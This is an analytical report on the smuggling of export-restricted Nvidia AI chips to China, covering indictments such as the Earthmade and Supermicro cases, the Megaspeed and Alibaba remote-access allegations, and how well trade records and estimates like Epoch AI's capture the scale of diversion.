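Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in California, allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, the servers contained A100 and H100 accelerators, and the alleged buyers included the Chinese government. Prosecutors indicted Lui on 29 September 2026 on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money, and federal agents arrested him two days later.

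The servers first went to Malaysia and Singapore, and exports to those countries needed no American licence at the time. One purchase order covered the 27 H100 servers on which the $281,000 price above is based, and a packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. The American export declaration for that shipment may have been truthful. The false statements that prosecutors describe were made to the manufacturers, in documents naming end users in Malaysia and Singapore.

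Soon after the 27 servers left, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all of them had gone to China. The newspaper does not explain why the partner sent the email or what the official did next. There is no public evidence that Malaysia passed the email to Washington, but if it did, the email could have been the first clue. The indictment also uses bank records, which show that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipment companies based in Malaysia.

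In the smaller Tampa case, four men allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never completed a property deal, to buy accelerators for China. Gerut reports that 400 A100s reached China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two later attempts, involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* gives the total value as about $3.89 million.

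Federal authorities arrested the four in November 2025. Investigators must have known about the network before then to disrupt its shipments, but the published accounts don't show when or how they learned of it.

In another case, in Los Angeles, prosecutors accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China through their company, ALX Solutions. Officers searched its office and took the pair's phones, which held messages about shipping through Malaysia, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The messages strengthened the case, but they can't have been the first clue, because officers must already have had grounds to search the office.

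### How long did discovery take?

The table shows the delay between the first publicly reported shipment and the first known official action. For Keelung, the delay is counted to the detentions because the date of the customs stop has not been published.

| Case | First clue on the public record | First known shipment | First known official action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lui and Earthmade | Not stated | 2023 | Indictment, 29 September 2026 | About 3 to 4 years |
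| Supermicro | Not stated; the company's own holds are the earliest known warning | 2024 | Commerce Department inspection, December 2025 | About 1 to 2 years |
| Tampa | Not stated | October 2024 | Arrests, November 2025; earlier action undated | Up to 13 months |
| Keelung | Probably irregularities noticed by customs | July 2025 or later | Detentions, May 2026 | Under 11 months |
| Houston | Not stated | October 2024 or later | Agents stopped 32 chips, 24 February 2025 | Under 5 months |
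| Singapore | Anonymous tip | Not stated | Arrests, by 3 March 2025 | Unknown |
| Malaysia | Customs inspection; reason not stated | June 2026 or earlier | Inspection, 5 June 2026 | Caught in transit |
| Georgia | Not stated; a seller's checks stopped the first order | None alleged | Charges, March 2026 | No shipment; about 29 months after the first order |

These delays are rough estimates. Agents may have been investigating Lui for years before the indictment, in which case the true delay was shorter. The Houston figure could be too short because it starts with Hsu's exports, while Fox dates the wider conspiracy to November 2023, about 15 months before agents stopped the chips in Atlanta. Even in Malaysia, the same syndicate could have sent other consignments before officers found this one.

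The alleged Supermicro diversions in the spring of 2025 moved more than $500 million worth of equipment in only a few weeks. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, so Chinese users may have had the accelerators for nearly two years before his arrest.

### Did any case begin with trade data?

No public account credits trade data with starting any of the eight investigations, but the data may still have played a part. Singapore's case began with a tip. In Malaysia and Keelung, officers may have acted on something in a declaration, but that would have been a check on one shipment rather than a search through many for a suspicious pattern. The other five cases could have begun with such a search, because American agents have access to export declarations. Fox also states that his affidavit leaves out some of what he knows.

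In at least three cases, authorities used trade records as evidence after the operation had been discovered. Agents in the Houston investigation searched export declarations after the logistics company told them about the pallets. This is the only one of the eight cases in which the published documents describe agents searching trade data. The Lui indictment relies on an order, a packing list and bank records, and the Keelung prosecutors allege that the suspects falsified an export declaration.

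Without the tip naming the New York shipping company, agents would have had to separate its filings from all other exports described as adapters. The company's declarations had some odd features, but honest shippers of cheap adapters might file similar forms. The stated final destination was an air freight facility, where nobody was likely to install the goods, and the filings continued for two months under the same vague description.

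Many of the better warning signs concerned the buyer. Hao Global had been inactive for a decade and then bought at least $60 million worth of accelerators from one supplier. Janford Realtor had completed no property deals and had no obvious need for hundreds of accelerators. The data centre named in the Keelung order allegedly could not power the servers, and shipment companies were paying Earthmade $176 million. Sellers and banks could have seen most of this before or soon after the goods left, but a customs officer would have seen very little of it in an accurate declaration for servers going to Malaysia.

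## How much chip diversion do trade data catch?

C4ADS, the research group that traced Pakistan's suppliers, has also searched trade records for restricted Nvidia chips. In September 2026 it reported 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Estimates of the total smuggled to China run to hundreds of thousands of chips, worth billions of dollars. Searches of open trade data have probably found well under 1 percent of that total, although nobody can calculate the exact share.

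### Fifty shipments through three countries

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) combines trade data from Southeast Asia with Chinese government records and corporate data. The 50 shipments date from 2023 to 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly, so it would have missed a server described only by its model number or a crate of chips labelled as toys.

The named chips were A100s, H100s (sometimes listed as GH100, the silicon inside an H100) and AD102s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Nvidia used the AD102 in the RTX 4090, a gaming card fast enough to need a licence for China, and in a slower card designed to stay within the export limits. A record that lists only "AD102" may therefore describe a legal product. None of these chips is from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which Epoch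 AI thinks made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

Some of the chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam and then to Hong Kong. Vietnam has plants that test chips, so the first leg could have been routine. The second leg is harder to explain, because sending an A100 or H100 to Hong Kong required an American licence that officials normally refused. But C4ADS had no access to licence files, so it could not rule out an approved sale.

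Two companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, dominated the Hong Kong side of the trade. Profit New traded $8.7 million worth of chips on one day in March 2025. If the $13.4 million that C4ADS found over three years includes all of that, one day accounts for about 65 percent of the total. Tom's Hardware suggests that the buyer was trying to buy before controls tightened in April. But those controls applied to the weaker H20, and the A100 and H100 had been restricted since 2022. Buyers who expected to lose access to the H20 may have been looking for substitutes.

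AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) had already identified six shipments of A100s and H100s in this trade, worth $642,060. Etron Vietnam sent ELB eight A100s in July 2024 and 16 in October. ELB is a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai, and Etron Vietnam appears to belong to the same group. C4ADS may have counted the same shipments, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

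The Malaysian shipments went by air to a company in Chengdu in February and March 2025. The records list the freight forwarder but not the supplier. One description was "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, since GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand and the H100 is a data centre chip. AEOW/INPACT suspect an attempt to disguise the goods, but a clerk's mistake is at least as likely, because a smuggler trying to hide an H100 would probably have left out its name.

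C4ADS writes that its totals "almost certainly understate the true volume" and argues that finding any such cases in open records points to a larger problem. That is plausible, but the records cannot show how much larger. Companies that write "H100" on a customs form are probably the least careful smugglers, or do not consider themselves smugglers.

### Fifty-six chips in Chinese contracts

C4ADS also searched the tenders and contracts of Chinese public institutions. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, when universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications platform from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

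Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s, a version of the A100 made for China, and ten RTX 4090s to control a container terminal remotely, but it had not yet awarded the contract. If the 56 chips include these 12, the total counts chips that the university had not bought.

Many of the chips were part of large orders for equipment from several manufacturers. C4ADS describes the chips as hidden in these orders, but a university fitting out a laboratory might well buy everything under one contract. Either way, a search of contract titles would miss the chips.

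These contracts name the end user, which the shipping records rarely do, but they do not show how or when the chips entered China. An A100 could have arrived legally before October 2022, and an A800 before the controls of late 2023. The contracts therefore show that restricted chips were on sale in China, but only some of the 56 necessarily involved smuggled chips.

Other searches suggest that 56 is a low count. In 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Tom's Hardware valued the chips in that investigation at $6.48 million over several years. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. A procurement record can describe a purchase that never went ahead, so the number of records is not a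 count of chips.

### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes accelerators in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely.

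The first estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI added up the cases alleged in indictments and press reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The median result was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

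For the second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sold. It assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each handled about 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, and added an allowance for chips that buyers imported without a middleman. This gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI gave the first calculation more weight, but the combined median is nearer the second because averaging two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up.

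The estimate depends most on the assumed share of smuggling that journalists and authorities have detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often as tax evaders. If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the alleged cases reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and under 190,000 at 80 percent.

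The Super Micro case and Megaspeed, the Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, also make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. Megaspeed's share is about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit in late 2025, though Megaspeed denies smuggling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of the missing chips at other warehouses. If so, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had partly allowed for this by treating any number of diverted Megaspeed chips from zero to 50,000 as possible.

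Grunewald and Fist produced an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, order large volumes from server makers and send some of the servers on to China. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. The table uses figures Epoch AI compiled to compare its own results with those of CNAS and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

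| Estimate | Year | Chips smuggled (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS assumptions about the number of sellers and their sales. Grunewald and Fist had a separate check on their result, based on 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers may have exaggerated, or several may have advertised the same servers.

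Later claims are higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis says restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. The Tom's Hardware article *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million B200s or about 2.1 million H200s by dividing by each chip's power rating. But servers also use power for ordinary processors, memory and fans. If SemiAnalysis included that power, and a server with eight accelerators draws 14 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would run only about 860,000 accelerators. SemiAnalysis has not published the number of chips behind its figure.

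In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power. He also cites a press report that a former Megaspeed executive helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. That claim comes from two unnamed people who know her. If true, it would account for more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined.

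Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters much. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. Later that year, after a report that $1 billion worth had reached China in three months, Nvidia said data centres built from smuggled products were a "losing proposition" because it supports only authorised products, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that by October 2026 Nvidia was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", and that an Israeli security firm had found 32 B300s on a state-owned Chinese company's network, a discovery that did not depend on trade records.

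Nvidia has a commercial interest in downplaying smuggling, since evidence of it strengthens the case for tighter controls. But its latest position and Epoch AI's estimate could both be right, because 660,000 H100-equivalents are only about 3 percent of the world's stock. They matter far more to China, which has much less computing power than the United States.

### Comparing the finds with the Super Micro case

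The $13.4 million that C4ADS found is about 0.5 percent of the roughly $2.5 billion that one Southeast Asian company allegedly spent on servers in the Super Micro case. The percentage would be higher if only some of those servers went to China. The indictment gives a dollar value only for servers diverted during a few weeks of spring 2025, at least $510 million, but another passage, quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that "most of the servers" the company ordered on the defendants' instructions went to China.

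| Servers in the Super Micro case | Value | The $13.4 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the company bought | About $2.5 billion | 0.5 percent |
| Half of the purchases, the minimum for "most" | $1.25 billion | 1.1 percent |
| Diverted from late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million | 2.6 percent or less |

Some evidence supports the larger numbers. Grunewald cites a press report that the buyer was OBON, a firm in Bangkok, and that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty* (2026), a court filing showed on 9 October 2026 that one defendant had pleaded guilty. The other two have not yet stood trial.

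None of these percentages is a detection rate. Calculating one would require knowing how much of the $2.5 billion appears in the shipments C4ADS found, and possibly none of it does. C4ADS reported shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, while the Super Micro servers allegedly went through Taiwan and, if the press report is right, Thailand. C4ADS's total also includes shipments from 2023, before the alleged scheme began. The dollar values are also hard to compare, because an exporter can understate the value of chips on a customs form, while the indictment uses the price of complete servers.

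Epoch AI's estimate gives a better denominator because it covers smuggling by every route. At the $35,000 per accelerator used in the Malaysian calculation above, 466,000 chips would cost about $16 billion, and $13.4 million is 0.08 percent of that. Across Epoch AI's range of 211,000 to 1.1 million chips, the share falls from about 0.2 percent to 0.03 percent. These figures assume that all 50 shipments were illegal. They also reflect only what a few researchers found by searching for product names, and a customs service with complete records might find a larger share.

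### Which routes can outsiders see?

C4ADS may have found shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia partly because those countries' records are available. AEOW/INPACT used records from the same three countries. Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had no shipment-level coverage in Godsey and Lincy's 2017 comparison. Coverage has since changed and may have widened, but finding nothing in Singapore could still mean only that nobody sells the records.

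A single purchase can send millions of dollars' worth of chips along such a route. In October 2024, Hao Global, the company in the Houston case, bought 60 H100 baseboards, each holding up to eight accelerators, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. The Wire China reports that a courier took them from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The purchase was worth 80 percent as much as all 50 shipments in C4ADS's report combined.

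| Route | Goods | What an outsider could probably find |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam to Hong Kong | A100s for ELB | The chips' name, the sender and the recipient |
| Malaysia to Chengdu | A100s and an "H100" | The chips' name, the freight forwarder and the recipient, but not the supplier |
| New York to Singapore to Hong Kong, by air | Hao Global's H100s | Little or nothing, since American air cargo records are generally exempt from disclosure |
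| United States to Taiwan to Southeast Asia to China | Super Micro servers | Perhaps the import into Southeast Asia; the boxes sent on to China were allegedly unmarked |
| Taiwan to Japan or Indonesia to China | B300 servers in the Keelung case | Little, because the suspects allegedly gave a false name for the goods |

Opening more records would not solve the last problem in the table. According to the Justice Department, Hao Global's owner and others also falsified shipping papers to misdescribe the goods and their recipients. Searching every country's customs data for "H100" would still miss those shipments. Tom's Hardware reports that the authorities discovered the Keelung operation during a drug-smuggling investigation, so the customs officers who stopped 56 of the servers may not have been looking for chips.

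Trade records reveal much more when the importer has nothing to hide from customs. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used records from ImportGenius, a commercial trade-data service, to trace the supplier of most of the nearly $2 billion in Nvidia products that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought. That is about 150 times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments. At the time, an ordinary company could import accelerators into Malaysia without an American licence, so it had little reason to disguise them. A smuggler would have needed to hide only the onward shipment from Malaysia to China.

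## Can import records lead to a large cluster and its users?

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the dispute over missing chips, was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its subsidiaries imported servers in their own names, so journalists were able to show from customs records that it had bought enough accelerators for a very large cluster (many servers linked to work on one task). Whether all the accelerators stayed where they arrived is still disputed. Evidence of who used them comes mostly from contracts, company filings and people who knew the business.

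An investigator has four questions to answer about such a buyer, and each depends on different records.

| Question | Records that can answer it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Did the buyer import the accelerators? | Import declarations and invoices | Customs, the seller and sometimes a trade-data company |
| Are they still there? | A list of serial numbers, checked on site against sales records | The operator and the manufacturers |
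| Are they linked in one cluster? | Network plans, orders for network equipment, leases and power contracts | The operator, its suppliers and its landlord |
| Who uses them? | Computing contracts, payments and login records | The operator, its customers and their banks |

### What the import records established

Bloomberg News used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, compiled by the commercial service Big Trade Data, to find the $4.6 billion of hardware and 136,000 accelerators mentioned earlier. According to Crypto News Navigator, more than half of the accelerators were from the Blackwell generation. C4ADS (2026) dates these imports from 2022 to 2025, but The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that Bloomberg counted from 2023 to November 2025. The later start is more likely, because Megaspeed was the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer until March 2023, when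 it changed owners and took its present name.

The New York Times found more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, between June 2024 and June 2025, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026).

The $4.6 billion could include some double counting. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries' import records would list it. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) cites shipment data showing that Megaspeed sent goods to its own subsidiaries in both countries. But the total leaves out anything Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary imported.

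Other records also indicate that Megaspeed operated on a large scale. Its total assets rose about 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. That total is a poor measure of imports because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions.

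The equipment orders are more useful. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists Speedmatrix's largest orders from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to the Chinese company Inspur. Speedmatrix ordered 6,516 servers with H100s or H200s for about $1.6 billion, or $244,000 each. At eight accelerators per server, that is about 52,000 accelerators. It also ordered 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these were probably racks of 72 accelerators, which would add another 18,000.

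One supplier's largest orders total about 70,000 accelerators, roughly half the number in the customs records. The orders make the import figure more credible but don't confirm it, because Reuters could not establish which ones were fulfilled.

The GB300 order dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. If Aivres delivered the racks, Megaspeed could still get Nvidia hardware through another company. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

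### Are the accelerators still there?

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after what it called "proactive monitoring" turned up suspicious activity. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) quotes the phrase from a joint statement with the Justice Department. The statement does not describe the monitoring, which may have included trade data.

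In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, American agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, investigators want to know whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies use advanced chips through overseas data centres. The authorities had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026.

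Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Singapore does not enforce other governments' unilateral export controls (Capital FM, *Suspected China spy linked to Nvidia’s ex-boss left in 2025, Megaspeed says*, 2026), so sending an accelerator abroad would not in itself be an offence there. Police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

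Megaspeed said in December 2025 that Malaysia's trade ministry, BIS and Nvidia had all carried out inspections or reviews, and that there was no evidence of illicit transfers. The Business Times asked the ministry whether it had made the checks and which sites they covered, but had received no answer by publication.

A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that American officials found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The chips had not gone to China, but they were not in use in Malaysia either, and boxed hardware is easier to send on than a running server.

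Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials had noticed that Megaspeed's imports seemed too large for the data centres it had disclosed, which added to suspicion of the company. Hardware stored until a building was finished would produce the same gap, and would fit Nvidia's later claim to have found the missing chips in warehouses.

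Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its accelerators. The census would settle the matter only if it matched serial numbers to sales records. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any accelerators, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

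On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes BIS as citing a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS did not claim that diversion had taken place, and it named no products or recipients.

### Restricted servers in Shanghai

The strongest public evidence of restricted hardware at a Chinese site indirectly linked to Megaspeed comes from loan documents. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg found a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data centre whose investors include companies with ties to Huang. A Chinese firm had pledged the rack as collateral and given its serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte of Taiwan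 as the maker. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack.

That refusal stopped the trace. The serial number showed what the rack was and who had made it, and with Gigabyte's sales file, an investigator could also have found the first buyer. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site, and Megaspeed's largest recorded orders were with Aivres, not Gigabyte.

Another lead came from a customs record showing that in May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan, a company active at the same site, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The paperwork described the goods as "storage chassis" but listed the customs code for servers and a price of $264,108 each. That is far too much for a storage chassis and close to the price of an H100 or H200 server.

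The mismatch would justify an inspection, though it could also come from a clerk's error in the description or quantity. At that price, the shipment held about 42 units, or some 330 accelerators if each unit was an eight-accelerator server. The published account does not name the sender, but even if all the accelerators had come from Megaspeed, they would be about 0.25 percent of its recorded imports.

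### Are they linked in one cluster?

An importer can receive accelerators at one address and install them in several buildings. A GB300 rack links its own 72 accelerators, but the operator needs fast network equipment to connect many racks. Megaspeed's internal records include purchases of network equipment from two Chinese suppliers, Ruijie and Accelink. Every large data centre buys such equipment, so an investigator would also need the quantities and the layout to tell whether the accelerators form one large cluster.

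Leases give a rough upper limit on the size of a cluster. The table assumes that all the leased capacity goes to eight-accelerator servers drawing 14 kilowatts each, the figure used above for the Keelung case. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* gives the capacity that Speedmatrix leased from DayOne, a Singapore data centre company.

| Landlord in Malaysia | Capacity | What happened | Accelerators it could power |
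|---|---|---|---|
| YTL | 96 megawatts | Agreement recorded in May 2025; delivery unconfirmed | 55,000 |
| Bridge Data Centres | 68.4 megawatts | Set aside for Megaspeed, then given to another company | 39,000 |
| DayOne | 18 megawatts | DayOne is ending the lease | 10,000 |
| Computility | 100 megawatts | Proposed in August 2025 for delivery in 2026 | 57,000 |

None of these sites could power all 136,000 accelerators, which would need about 240 megawatts. A single training job can run across several sites, but it needs very fast connections between them, and the published accounts mention none. On this evidence, Megaspeed probably had several clusters of up to tens of thousands of accelerators, and some hardware that was not yet running.

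### Who uses them?

The New York Times alleges that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia hardware at YTL's data centre in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. According to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, the newspaper cited five people familiar with the arrangement. Two of them said that Alibaba committed to becoming a customer, Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money for the chips, and a company such as YTL housed them. They said Alibaba and its customers then used the chips remotely. The data reportedly travelled by cable from Malaysia to Singapore and on to China.

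The intelligence firm Infrawatch found that systems connected to YTL's network at the site, including software for remotely monitoring data centre equipment, carried Alibaba's name. This supports the claim that Alibaba was involved there, but does not show which accelerators Alibaba used or what it ran on them.

YTL calls the reports "completely untrue". In Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, the company says it rents out space, power, cooling and connectivity to several global customers. It mainly denies that chips were transferred to Chinese customers, whereas the newspaper claims that Alibaba used chips that stayed in Johor. A data centre's landlord also may not know who logs in to a tenant's servers.

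Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" but has not addressed the specific allegations. Alibaba says Apex Enterprise Solutions, its Singapore subsidiary, never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

Company records do connect Alibaba to the hardware. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security, and the pledge was still active in November 2026. Apex also appears repeatedly in Megaspeed's internal records as a customer for computing services, and some of the quantities match Speedmatrix's equipment orders:

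- Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres. A $445 million agreement listed among Apex's transactions covers 2,248 computing modules.
- A $1.1 billion agreement in the same group adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. Divided by the 249 GB300 modules that Speedmatrix ordered, that is exactly 180 petaflops each, which is also the usual 16-bit rating of a 72-accelerator rack.

Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and they suggest that Speedmatrix bought this equipment to serve Apex. A customs record would have named only Speedmatrix. But the contracts do not show who ultimately used the computing power or whether anyone in China accessed it. Alibaba sells cloud services, so the user could have been one of its customers, possibly outside China.

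### Why remote access breaks the trail

When a company in China rents accelerators in Johor, customs records correctly show an import into Malaysia by a Malaysian company. They do not identify the Chinese customer, because only data crosses the border between them and customs does not record data. The operator can also reassign the same server to a new customer the next day, long after the import declaration was filed.

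Megaspeed's records include monthly service agreements with Apex of about $14 million to $16 million in late 2024. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each accelerator, $15 million a month would pay for about 10,000 accelerators running continuously. With only these agreements, an investigator would know the customer and the approximate scale of the arrangement, but not which servers the customer was using.

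Before November 2026 this kind of rental was often lawful, because American rules controlled the hardware but did not fully cover cloud services in other countries. The New York Times wrote in 2025 that serving Chinese customers remotely was "not necessarily illegal", but could be unlawful if a company did it on behalf of a Chinese company. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought Nvidia servers after signing up a Shanghai start-up as a client, and export lawyers thought the deal complied with the restrictions then in force, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. The United States now requires licences for some of these services.

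Much therefore depends on whether Megaspeed was buying hardware for its own business or for Alibaba. Apex is a subsidiary of Alibaba, so the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent would have applied to it. One record from March 2025 shows a refundable deposit from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules, or about $3.4 million each, slightly more than Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres for each GB300 module. Advancing the whole price of the equipment would suggest that Apex was the buyer, but the deposit was refundable, and a pledge gives a creditor security without making it the owner.

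Megaspeed's ownership raises the same legal question. When reporters visited the registered address of its parent, the Singapore company Swiftdata, they found what appeared to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata. C4ADS thinks some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, and the letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that most of Megaspeed's executives were based there. If Megaspeed was headquartered in China, its imports would have needed licences even if every server had stayed in Malaysia.

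### Could someone import 100,000 accelerators unnoticed?

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators is somewhat smaller than Megaspeed's recorded imports. With eight accelerators in each server, and the H100 server price of $281,000 used earlier, it would need:

100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 servers

12,500 × $281,000 ≈ $3.5 billion

12,500 ÷ 72 ≈ 174 shipments

The last line uses the size of the consignment that Malaysian customs stopped in June 2026. Speedmatrix received more than that number of shipments in about a year, though not necessarily of the same size.

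Whether a large cluster stands out in monthly trade totals depends on how quickly its servers arrive. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese figures that put Malaysia's GPU imports at $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025. An extra $3.5 billion worth of servers in one month would exceed the record set that April. Spread over a year, they would add about $290 million a month, less than a fifth of the average for those four months. Few analysts would notice that increase, because monthly imports had risen by more than $1.3 billion between February and March alone.

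Records of individual shipments would make a lone importer much easier to spot. A company with little history that received 174 consignments of servers would be near the top of any list of buyers. Megaspeed attracted attention this way, and the Commerce Department was already investigating it in 2024. Megaspeed kept importing for months, because an ordinary Malaysian buyer needed no American licence and a large volume of imports was not evidence of a crime.

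Suppose 50 companies each bought 250 servers for one cluster. Each would spend about $70 million and receive three or four shipments in the year, which would look normal for a medium-sized cloud company. An analyst might still group them by shared addresses, directors or suppliers, as C4ADS did with Pakistan's buyers. If the companies had no visible links, import records would probably not show that their purchases were connected.

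The servers' final location is harder to hide. A single cluster of all 12,500 would draw about 175 megawatts before cooling, so somebody would have to build or lease a very large site and connect it to the grid. The buyer could avoid this by running several smaller clusters, which would be enough for many uses, including answering requests from a model's users.

**Chinese-made accelerators.** A cluster of Huawei accelerators in China could leave no import record of a finished accelerator or server. Customs data might show some of the parts, such as memory or the chips that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC through front companies, but these would be recorded under broad codes, perhaps years before the cluster was built.

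Construction plans can help show which chips a cluster is meant to use. Operators designed the Shanghai site for as many as 800,000 servers, according to local media, and plans reviewed by Bloomberg set out its total computing power and energy supply. Bloomberg concluded that Chinese chips could hardly deliver that much computing with that much energy. The plans cannot show what the operators have installed, however. The 800,000 figure also needs caution, because eight accelerators per server would mean 6.4 million in total. Either most of the servers would be of other kinds, or the target is unrealistic.

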